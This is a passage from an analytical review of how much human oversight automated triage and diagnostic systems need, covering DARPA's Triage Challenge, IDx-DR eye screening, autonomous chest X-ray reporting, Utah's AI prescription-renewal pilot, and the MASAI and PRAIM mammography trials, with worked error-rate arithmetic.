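The advice on privacy is more concrete. The experts whom Dhara and Radianti consulted would remove identifying details from stored data and forbid its commercial use. They accepted that a team often cannot get consent in an emergency. In one of the reviewed papers, Harbers and colleagues argue that the benefits of gathering information in a rescue far outweigh the loss of privacy, as long as the information stays with rescue organisations and is used only for the rescue. Too much caution can also harm a response. After the 2005 London bombings, agencies misread data protection law and failed to share information, which led to mistakes.

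Wang and colleagues tested their framework with an exercise that raises the question of whom to help first. After a typhoon, a team wants to fly a drone over a damaged hospital, and on the way the camera may show other people in distress. Wang and colleagues advise the team to decide beforehand how it will respond if this happens, but do not rank the hospital against the people in the street. Battistuzzi and colleagues describe an example from Brandão and colleagues in which the flight plan introduces bias. A drone based in a city centre full of students finds many people quickly, but most are young and likely to survive anyway, while older people further out wait. This search would look successful if judged by the number of people found. Dhara and Radianti's experts would set priorities by the severity of the damage and check for bias afterwards, which helps only if the first measurements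 are sound.

None of the three sets a numerical error limit. Dhara and Radianti's experts listed "inaccuracy control" and "failure minimization" without saying how much inaccuracy or failure is too much. Wang and colleagues warn that the technology industry's readiness to accept failure may not suit humanitarian work. Some failures are unavoidable, though, and a coordinator could not use their framework to decide whether 80% sensitivity is good enough. A single limit could hardly suit mapping, deliveries and the search for survivors, but the guidance could still require each organisation to set its own limit before a mission and record whether it kept to it.

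### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage is a miss, in which a severely injured person gets too low a priority and so waits too long or goes to a hospital without a trauma team. Over-triage is a false alarm, in which a person with lesser injuries takes up care meant for the severely injured. The limits usually quoted from the American College of Surgeons (ACS), which sets standards for trauma centres in the United States, are about 5% for under-triage and up to 35% for over-triage. The College revises its standards, so a trauma service should check the current edition.

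The limits differ because under-triage does more harm than over-triage. An under-triaged person may bleed to death from a wound that surgeons could have repaired, whereas an over-triaged person usually takes up some of a trauma team's time. Ambulance crews work quickly and with little information, so they can avoid nearly all under-triage only by sending trauma teams many people who turn out not to need them.

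Both limits are a form of system-level oversight. Nobody at the roadside knows for certain who is severely injured. Hospitals establish that later, often with a score that combines the worst injuries in different parts of the body. They then audit the triage decisions as a group.

The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what they are percentages of. Suppose a disaster leaves 1,000 casualties, 100 of them severely injured, and a triage system marks some people as urgent. Auditors count the two errors in different ways, and each row of the table shows a result within the limits of 5% and 35%.

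| Under-triage is a share of | Over-triage is a share of | Severely injured people not marked urgent | Other people marked urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the severely injured | everyone else | 5 | 315 |
| the severely injured | those marked urgent | 5 | 51 |
| those not marked urgent | those marked urgent | 45 | 29 |

In the top row, the limits amount to 95% sensitivity and 65% specificity. The system marks 410 people as urgent, and fewer than a quarter of them are severely injured. If over-triage is instead a share of those marked urgent, the system may wrongly mark only 51 people, which is 35% of the 146 it marks. The bottom row follows the Cribari matrix, a table that many American hospitals use for audits. The 45 missed people are just under 5% of the 916 whom the system did not mark, so a service could overlook almost half of the severely injured and still report meeting the limit. The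 1% false-alarm limit in the drone example is misleading in the same way, but here the problem is missed casualties.

The generous limit on over-triage also depends on the trauma centre having room. On an ordinary day, patients arrive a few at a time. After a disaster, hospitals might be able to take only 100 people in the first hours. If they chose at random among the 410 people marked urgent in the top row, they would admit about 23 of the severely injured, compared with about 65 if they chose among the 146 in the middle row. False alarms then cause deaths too, and a limit of 35% may be too loose.

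### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, held a competition from 2024 to 2026 to develop drones and ground robots that find casualties and assess their injuries. According to a programme summary from DARPA (2026), autonomy was optional in the first year, preferred in the second and required in the third.

The finals took place in November 2026 at Disaster City in College Station, Texas. In the scenario, a tornado had just struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements or slumped in cars, and others wandered around asking for help.

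DARPA explains the scoring in *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*. The robots first had to pass four separate tests, called gates:

- In the search gate, robots had 15 minutes to find casualties. Early finds earned more points, and every false alarm lowered the score.
- In the rapid triage gate, they had five minutes to pick out the severely injured. The organisers gave them the casualties' positions, so that the score reflected only the assessment.
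- In the trauma gate, they reported the type and place of each injury, how alert the casualty was and how urgently the person needed evacuation.
- In an optional gate, they measured heart and breathing rates from a distance.

Robots that passed at full autonomy then worked with medics, who provided the hands-on care. Half of the score in this part depended on how quickly and accurately the robots located casualties and gave them a first triage category. Another 20% depended on the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time, and the remaining 30% on correct evacuation decisions.

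A team also received 15 extra points if its machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. If the score is out of 100, as the weights imply, that bonus adds as many points as treating an additional 75% of the severely injured in time, ignoring any effect on the other measures. Rewarding autonomy makes sense in a contest meant to develop it, but in a real disaster the same incentive would discourage operators from taking control when a robot was making mistakes.

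The trauma gate gives under-triage and over-triage equal weight, because its score is the share of assessments that are right. A robot loses as much for sending a dying person to the back of the queue as for sending someone with a sprained wrist to the front. It also loses no more for a wrong assessment than for a missing one, although a medic may be less likely to check a casualty with a reassuring label than one with no label. The exercise with medics partly distinguishes under-triage from over-triage, because it counts a severely injured person who waits too long as untreated.

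DARPA awarded the $1.5 million grand prize to RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots, for saving the most lives in the exercise with medics. The runner-up, DART, had won the prizes for search, rapid triage and trauma assessment but saved fewer lives in that exercise, which is a reason to test robots together with the people who will use them. The ranking does not show how many severely injured people the winning robots classed as minor cases, so nobody can compare the robots with the ACS limits.

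DARPA's 2025 results suggest that a good score in one setting is weak evidence of performance in another, as with the drone detectors trained on one kind of terrain. DARPA added up the injuries each team identified correctly and subtracted penalties for wrong reports. DART finished first with 728 points, 536 from one run and 192 from the other. UAS-DTU scored 109 in DART's better run but beat DART in the other with 278. The runs may have differed in how many points were available, but that would not explain why the teams changed order.

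A parallel competition tested software that predicts from medical data which casualties will need a life-saving intervention. DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data* states that a team could win a prize in 2025 only if it beat a standard algorithm and exceeded separate minimums for sensitivity, specificity and lead time (how early the warning comes). Separate minimums are closer to the ACS approach than a single score is, because a team cannot offset missed casualties with fewer false alarms.

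### Delegating decisions on which medics disagree

A robot's report that someone has a broken leg is either right or wrong, but experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first when two people need the only available medic. DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, studies decisions of this kind and when people would be willing to delegate them to software.

Since there is no agreed right answer, the programme cannot count errors as the Triage Challenge does. Its researchers try to identify the attributes that guide trusted medics' decisions, such as how much weight someone gives to the chance of survival, and build software that decides in a similar way. In the evaluation DARPA planned, people and software respond to the same scenarios. Triage professionals review the responses without knowing which came from a machine, and choose which decision-maker they would delegate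 to.

Hiding the source of each response keeps prejudice for or against machines out of the comparison. But willingness to delegate measures trust, and professionals may trust a decision-maker more because they share its mistaken assumption. The method also moves human judgement earlier, so that people choose whose priorities the software should follow and whether to rely on it, but do not necessarily approve its decision about a particular casualty. They would therefore still need to check how often casualties die after the software gives them low priority, including when reviewers liked its reasoning.

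### When no medic is available

The main argument for relaxing oversight is that there may be nobody to provide it. Elenberg, a member of a Carnegie Mellon University team in the Triage Challenge, says in eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* that mass-casualty incidents have too few responders. If medics had to confirm every label before anyone could act on it, they would spend their time on the task the robots were meant to take over.

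The numbers support this up to a point. Suppose medics can reach 200 of the 1,000 casualties in the first hour. Visiting casualties in no particular order, they would reach about 20 of the 100 severely injured. If they went only to the 410 people marked urgent in the top row of the table, they would reach about 46, even though no medic had checked the labels.

However, the five severely injured people whom the software missed are worse off, because it cut each person's chance of seeing a medic in the first hour from one in five to zero. The error is also likely to go unnoticed, because the medics are busy elsewhere.

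Beating a random order is also an easy test. Software with only 50% sensitivity and the same 65% specificity would raise the number of severely injured people reached from 20 to about 27, while 50 others would lose their chance of early help. Medics don't choose at random. They can see heavy bleeding and hear people call out, though this may cause them to miss someone who is unconscious. The fair comparison is with medics working without the software, and the results should include the people the software made worse off as well as the average.

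The harm from a wrong low-priority label depends on what happens next. A mislabelled person waits longer but may still survive if medics eventually work through the whole list, whereas the decision is final if the last evacuation vehicle leaves without them. Under the threshold rule from the first section, if overlooking a severely injured person is 50 times as bad as a wasted visit, a low priority is justified only when the probability of severe injury is below about 2%. Fewer than 1% of the people left unmarked are severely injured in the top two rows of the table, but nearly 5% are in the bottom row, so the system would fail this test there despite meeting its official limits.

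The case for letting robots raise a casualty's priority without approval is therefore stronger than the case for letting them lower it. A wrong upgrade usually means one unnecessary visit, although too many would overwhelm the medics. A low priority should be provisional, and a medic should reassess the casualty. If no medic is free, a robot should do so from a new viewpoint or with another sensor. Repeated assessment also matters because injured people can deteriorate. DARPA included casualties whose condition changed during the scenario, and its 2026 data competition scored continuous triage as well as the initial assessment.

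If no medic is coming, a triage label helps only if someone or something else can act on it. Citing the shortage of surgeons in large battles and disasters, DARPA has opened another competition, *Surgical*, for robots that would assist surgeons and eventually perform complex trauma operations independently. But a false alarm would then mean an unnecessary operation, which is far worse than an unnecessary visit from a medic, so the shortage justifies less autonomy in surgery than in triage. The shortage also doesn't justify skipping tests beforehand on casualties whose injuries the developers already know.

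## Diabetic eye screening without a doctor's review

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision to it each year. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), a program that looks for the disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result that no clinician has to confirm. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

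### From photograph to referral

A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's server. Within seconds, one algorithm checks whether the photographs are sharp, well exposed and show the right part of the retina. If they aren't, the staff member tries again. After three failed attempts, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times. In the trial that led to the authorisation, about 65% of patients needed only one round of photographs, and about 24% needed the drops.

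Once the photographs are good enough, a second algorithm looks for signs of the disease, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the doctor receives the instruction "refer to an eye care professional" if the software detects more than mild retinopathy, and "rescreen in 12 months" if it doesn't.

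Some patients get neither result because their photographs remain unusable. They may have a cataract or retinopathy that threatens their sight, so the clinic must retest or refer them, according to the FDA's decision summary (reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, 2018). In the trial, 10 of the 33 patients with unusable photographs had more than mild retinopathy. The drone detectors in the earlier darkness tests had no check for unusable images.

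### A trial with limits fixed in advance

In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the images for the software after four hours of training. Once the software had given its result, a certified photographer took a scan that shows swelling and wide-angle images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the staff's images. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographer's images and scan without knowing the software's result.

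The trial plan set minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. A developer who sees the results before the minimums and the software are fixed can choose minimums that the software meets or adjust its decision threshold. IDx, which made the software, paid for the trial, so an outside contractor locked the software before the first patient arrived and blocked the company's access to it until the data were final.

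For 819 patients, both the software and the experts produced a usable result. Of these, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them. It also flagged 65 of the other 621 patients. Midway through the study, recruiters sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases, and the planned analysis corrected the specificity for this. Sensitivity was 87.2% and the corrected specificity was 90.7%. The software could read the photographs of 96.1% of the patients the experts had graded.

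These figures are above the minimums, but the trial didn't show that the true sensitivity is above 85%. With only 198 cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did. To rule out a true sensitivity below 85% with the same observed result, the trial would have needed nearly 900 patients with the disease.

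The table shows what each level of performance would mean for 1,000 patients with readable photographs, if 10% of them had more than mild retinopathy.

| Level of performance | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the trial | 87.2% | 90.7% | 13 | 84 |
| Minimum set in the plan | 85% | 82.5% | 15 | 158 |
| Level the test had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% | 25 | 203 |

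If the software performed as well as it did in the trial, it would refer 171 people, and about half of them would have the disease. The share was higher in the trial (73%) because the disease was more common among its patients (about 24%).

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the clinic photographs, which beginners took, and partly to the stricter comparison. In the laboratory test, the experts had graded the same photographs that the software analyzed, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. Benchmarks for drone searches have the same flaw. The clinic trial avoided it by giving the experts better images than the software had.

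### Why the FDA accepted the misses

The FDA accepted a system that misses about one case in eight partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can still find it, according to the decision summary. Patients should also keep seeing an eye specialist as usual, who may find some of the cases the system missed. A false alarm leads to an examination that guidelines recommend every year anyway.

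The software missed 13 in 100 cases, mostly less advanced ones, so the average miss was less serious than one would assume from its sensitivity alone. It flagged every patient whose retinopathy was above the lowest grade that counted as a case, including all 16 with the most advanced form. It found 37 of the 38 patients whom experts judged to have sight-threatening disease from photographs alone, and 47 of 51 when the experts also used the scans for swelling.

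Software that misses a case today will probably miss it again next week. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each with two cameras, and 23 of them got the same result every time. A second test would cut misses from 13 in 100 to fewer than 2 only if they were random. Screening a year later helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see by then, so the argument from repeated screening would fail for an illness that does serious harm within months.

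Relying on the yearly specialist examination as a second check is in tension with the case for IDx-DR, which is that many patients never have that examination. Their only second check is the software's next screening, and a negative result could make them less inclined to see a specialist.

Still, many of them would realistically get no examination otherwise. If only half of the 100 people with the disease see a specialist, at least 50 go undetected, compared with 13 if all 100 have the software's test during a visit to their usual doctor. Specialists miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. The software does well by the "no worse than a human" standard, although those doctors examined different patients.

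The gain depends on people acting on their referrals. If only half of the 87 people the software correctly flags go to the specialist, about 44 get help, which is no improvement on half of all patients seeing a specialist directly. The evidence on attendance is encouraging. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine [LSHTM], 2026) reports that patients who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up as a comparison group. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues in which an autonomous system raised completion of the screening itself to 100% among young people with diabetes.

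Under the threshold rule from the first section, if a miss is counted as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, a patient should see a specialist when the chance of disease is above about 2%. At a base rate of 10%, every patient is above that threshold before the test, which fits the guideline that all patients should have regular examinations. A negative result lowers the chance to 1.6%, so skipping the specialist becomes reasonable. In the trial, however, 4.3% of the patients with negative results had the disease, so by the same rule all of them should have seen a specialist. A clinic whose patients have poorly controlled diabetes therefore has less reason to rely on a negative result, even if the software is just as sensitive there.

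### What replaces the doctor's review

Nobody approves or supervises individual IDx-DR results, so nearly all the oversight is at system level, and much of it is limits on use. The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only photographs from one model of camera. A doctor must order the test and advise the patient on the result.

The warnings also exclude every other eye disease, which can disadvantage patients because a specialist looking for retinopathy may also notice glaucoma. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only 5 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about 2 of the other 6 had some form of the disease. These cases don't count as misses in the sensitivity figure because the software isn't designed to find glaucoma.

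The FDA used De Novo, its procedure for devices with no approved predecessor. This created a category that the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists as "retinal diagnostic software device", with special controls that later products must also meet. Developers must test the software under realistic conditions, report confidence intervals, train operators and show that the training works. They must also specify in writing beforehand how large a software change would require a new submission to the FDA. This matters because an update that improves specificity can reduce sensitivity without anyone noticing.

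None of these special controls requires a developer to keep measuring sensitivity once clinics are using the product. General device rules require manufacturers to report serious injuries and malfunctions, but a missed patient goes home, and the damage may appear years later. A clinic network could estimate how many patients the product misses by sending a random sample of those with negative results to a specialist. If 1.6% of negative results were wrong, 500 examinations would reveal about eight misses. Such sampling is more practical here than in the drone example, where only about one unflagged image in 10,000 showed a person.

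*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the developer also assumes contractual liability in place of the clinicians, and calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It makes sense for a family doctor who can't interpret a photograph of the retina and so can't catch an error. It also gives the developer a financial incentive to prevent missed cases. The strength of that incentive depends on the contract and on whether a patient who loses sight years later can connect the loss to one negative result.

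### Later eye-screening systems

Once the category existed, other companies could apply through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA cleared EyeArt in August 2020 and AEYE-DS in November 2022 (Innolitics, 2020; Innolitics, 2022). The manufacturer of IDx-DR has reported that over 1,000 clinics use it.

Newer versions are designed for cheaper equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study of LumineticsGo, which works with a handheld camera that more clinics could afford. The camera takes one photograph of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. The original trial therefore can't establish the new version's sensitivity, so the company ran another trial at eight clinics, again comparing the system with expert readers.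 Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, likewise tested AEYE-DS against expert readers in three trials with more than 1,200 patients.

### Chest X-rays reported by software alone

Chest X-rays are a harder case, because a patient who has one often already has symptoms and may not be due for another. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts Britain's shortage of radiologists at 30% and estimates that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Software could reduce radiologists' workload by issuing the report when it finds nothing abnormal and leaving the rest to them. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first product to receive a European CE mark for this use.

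A missed tumour is far worse than an X-ray that a radiologist reads unnecessarily, so developers set the threshold to avoid misses. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%. The low specificity does less harm than it would in eye screening, since a radiologist would have read the X-ray anyway. But a false alarm can still influence the radiologist and lead to needless tests.

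The largest recent British test was a silent trial, in which nobody acted on the software's results. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran Annalise on 63,083 X-rays at five hospital sites. The software classed 12,422 (20%) as normal. Experts found 31 clinically significant misses among these, mostly subtle or overlapping abnormalities.

Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all the X-rays, but radiologists would still have read the 80% that the software classed as abnormal. Of the X-rays that would have gone without a human report, 0.25%, or one in 400, contained a significant miss. An earlier British study of ChestLink had a similar result. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* gives 15 clinically significant disagreements and 9,821 normal X-rays that the software could have reported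 by itself, a rate of about 0.15%. Neither figure shows whether the software is worse than a radiologist, who also misses things. In the silent trial, experts reviewed only the cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed, so abnormalities that both missed were not counted.

British hospitals can't yet use software in this way. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* explains that only trained people may be responsible for evaluating an X-ray and that AI may only support them. The rule covers X-rays because they use ionising radiation, which retinal photographs do not. Whether it applies therefore depends on how the image is made, regardless of how often the software misses something or how much harm a miss does.

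Nash and colleagues want regulators to decide what level of safety would justify changing the law. They note that hospitals usually find errors by comparing one reader's report with another's, which they could no longer do. They suggest that radiologists instead read a random sample of the X-rays that software has reported as normal. If the software made one significant miss in every 400 of these, a sample of 1,000 would contain two or three on average. A sample of that size might reveal a serious failure but not a gradual decline. Responsibility is also unsettled, because current instructions for radiology software usually make the clinician responsible for every decision, which is hard to apply when no clinician has seen the image.

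An independent commission set up by Britain's medical regulator addressed both problems in September 2026. It recommended that new systems start under close supervision, gain fuller authorisation as they prove themselves, and be monitored throughout their working life (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The commission recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI fails, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The government has not yet decided which recommendations to adopt.

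A pilot in Singapore falls between full review and none. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a clinic where, since January 2025, family doctors have been able to act immediately on X-rays that the AI software classes as normal. A radiologist still reports every X-ray, and reports these by the following day. A problem that the software misses can then be treated a day late instead of going unnoticed, but the radiologists have no less work.

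### General-purpose models

The systems described so far each answer one narrow question. Developers are now building medical products on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the FDA had cleared one of the first such products for chest X-rays. The product helps detect and locate several kinds of abnormality but does not replace the person who reads the image.

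Other products, such as Aidoc's First Read, draft the whole report. The FDA gave First Read a "breakthrough" designation in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale. In a study summarised in ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), 88.4% of AI-written reports met the standard test of acceptability, a similar share to radiologists' own reports. The AI reports were more sensitive but less specific for abnormalities that needed referral, and they needed revision more often. Most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace their own.

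AI-drafted chest X-ray reports can already save time when a radiologist signs them off. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* tested Janus-Pro-CXR, an adapted foundation model, with 296 patients. The reports improved and reading time fell by 18.3%. Because the model and the radiologist worked together, these results are only weak evidence of how the model would perform alone.

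The IDx-DR approach is difficult to extend to a model that diagnoses any condition. The trial could measure sensitivity because it involved one disease, one camera and a defined group of patients. Someone who describes a headache to a chatbot might have any of dozens of conditions, with different base rates and different harms from a missed diagnosis. A regulator could set minimum standards for the most dangerous of these, but a model could perform well on average across all of them and still perform poorly on one.

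In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Renewing prescriptions is a more limited task than diagnosis, and the agent may not start new ones, change treatment or handle controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. This agreement relieves Doctronic of some legal risk, whereas the maker of IDx-DR took on risk that clinicians would otherwise bear.

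The pilot removes human approval in stages. According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews renewals afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician, and that reviewers agreed with 91% of its recommendations. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review.

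If each of the next 1,000 patients made one request and these rates held, the agent would renew about 65 prescriptions that a physician would have questioned, and the physician would see them only after the pharmacy had. Some of those disagreements may be trivial, but the agreement rate doesn't distinguish them from dangerous ones. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the state's AI office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician reviews every recommendation. In the second phase, physicians will still review every renewal, but only after it reaches the pharmacy.

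## Breast screening with fewer human readers

Breast screening programmes in Europe have traditionally used double reading, in which two radiologists check each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) for signs of cancer. If they disagree or find a case difficult, a consensus meeting or a third reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Germany the two radiologists work independently, while in the Swedish region of Skåne the second can see the first one's assessment.

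Double reading takes a lot of work for each additional cancer it finds. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. Double reading still misses cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

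Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. When researchers reviewed the earlier mammograms, they found highly suspicious signs in about 20% to 30% of cases, which readers had plainly missed. The other cancers were harder to see or had not yet developed, so even perfect reading would not eliminate interval cancers.

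### How MASAI assigned readers by risk score

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the examinations that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women took part at four sites in south-west Sweden. After each examination, the hospital's image system assigned the woman at random to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

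Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had to read the images before switching the marks on. Lång and colleagues analysed results from the first 80,000 women early, to check that the trial was safe. The table shows what radiologists found in the software group at that point.

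| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

These figures are one reason a programme might vary the number of readers. If one reader misses a tenth of the cancers that two would find, a second reading would find one more cancer in about every 140 examinations with a score of 10, but only one in about every 46,000 with a score of 1 to 7. In MASAI, the level of oversight depended on the patient, whereas the matrix by Kandikatla and Radeljić in the first section sets a single level for a whole system.

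The drawback is that a cancer gets only one human reader if the software gives it a low score. In earlier studies of the same version, 45% of interval cancers came from examinations scored 10, so more than half would have had a single reader under MASAI's rules. A low score may also make that reader less careful. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists, hoping that low scores would prevent needless recalls and high scores would prevent missed cancers. If a low score instead led a radiologist to overlook a tumour, the table would not show it, though the tumour might appear later as an interval cancer.

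The radiologists used their own judgment even when scores were high. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Of those recalled, 72% had cancer.

### Cancers, false alarms and interval cancers

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers detected and the false alarms for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers, which took two more years of follow-up to count. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

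| Result | With software | Double reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
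| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) | |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | |

With the software, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, but there were only seven more false alarms.

The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 with double reading, or 12% fewer with the software. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that the software prevents interval cancers. Its main purpose was to establish that the software does not cause an unacceptable increase in them, so the researchers had to define how large an increase would be acceptable.

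### The non-inferiority margin

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the existing one. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they will tolerate. The new method passes only if the whole confidence interval is within that margin. MASAI's margin was 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.2. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, so the software passed.

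The double-reading group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so 20% more would be 2.11. The researchers were therefore willing to accept up to 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,800 women screened. In a programme that screens a million women, that would be about 350 extra interval cancers. The actual result is compatible with anything from 0.62 fewer to 0.32 more per 1,000.

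Lång and colleagues say they chose the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against reading workload, but they don't show how they arrived at the number. In the trial, the software saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women, or 18 hours of work at the 50 readings an hour that they assume. At the limit of the margin, a programme would accept one extra interval cancer for every 52 hours of radiologists' time it saved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the radiologists use the time. If they used it to screen women who would otherwise get no mammogram, using the software could well prevent more harm than it caused.

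Because there were so few interval cancers, the software had to do better than the margin suggests to pass. With 93 in each group, the confidence interval would have reached about 1.33, and the software would have failed despite matching double reading. It needed roughly 11% fewer interval cancers than double reading, and it had 12% fewer. In a much larger trial with the same margin, software that was somewhat worse than double reading could pass.

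A percentage margin also allows more harm where the base rate is higher. In a programme with three interval cancers per 1,000 women, perhaps because it screens women less often, a 20% margin would allow 0.6 extra per 1,000.

During the trial, the researchers had a cruder safeguard. They could stop the trial if the software group's detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. They checked the rate only after 80,000 women had enrolled, about half of them in the software group, so a fall to 3 would have left about 80 cancers undetected by then. They also monitored the overall recall rate throughout, because a drop could have been an early sign of missed cancers. The software group's detection rate turned out to be 6.1 per 1,000.

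### PRAIM and its safety net

Germany's PRAIM study was larger than MASAI but was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each chose, for each examination, whether to use a viewer with software from the German company Vara. An examination counted towards the software group if at least one of them used the viewer.

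The software tagged 59% of the examinations in this group as normal before anyone read them. The 1.5% that it rated most suspicious had a "safety net": the radiologist first read the images without help, and if they saw nothing wrong, an alert showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their reading in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

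An alert of this kind can only lead to more checks, so a radiologist who wrongly accepts one causes a false alarm, while one who wrongly accepts a "normal" tag may miss a cancer. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those the software was unsure about. They still found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal, which would have gone undetected if the software had been the only reader.

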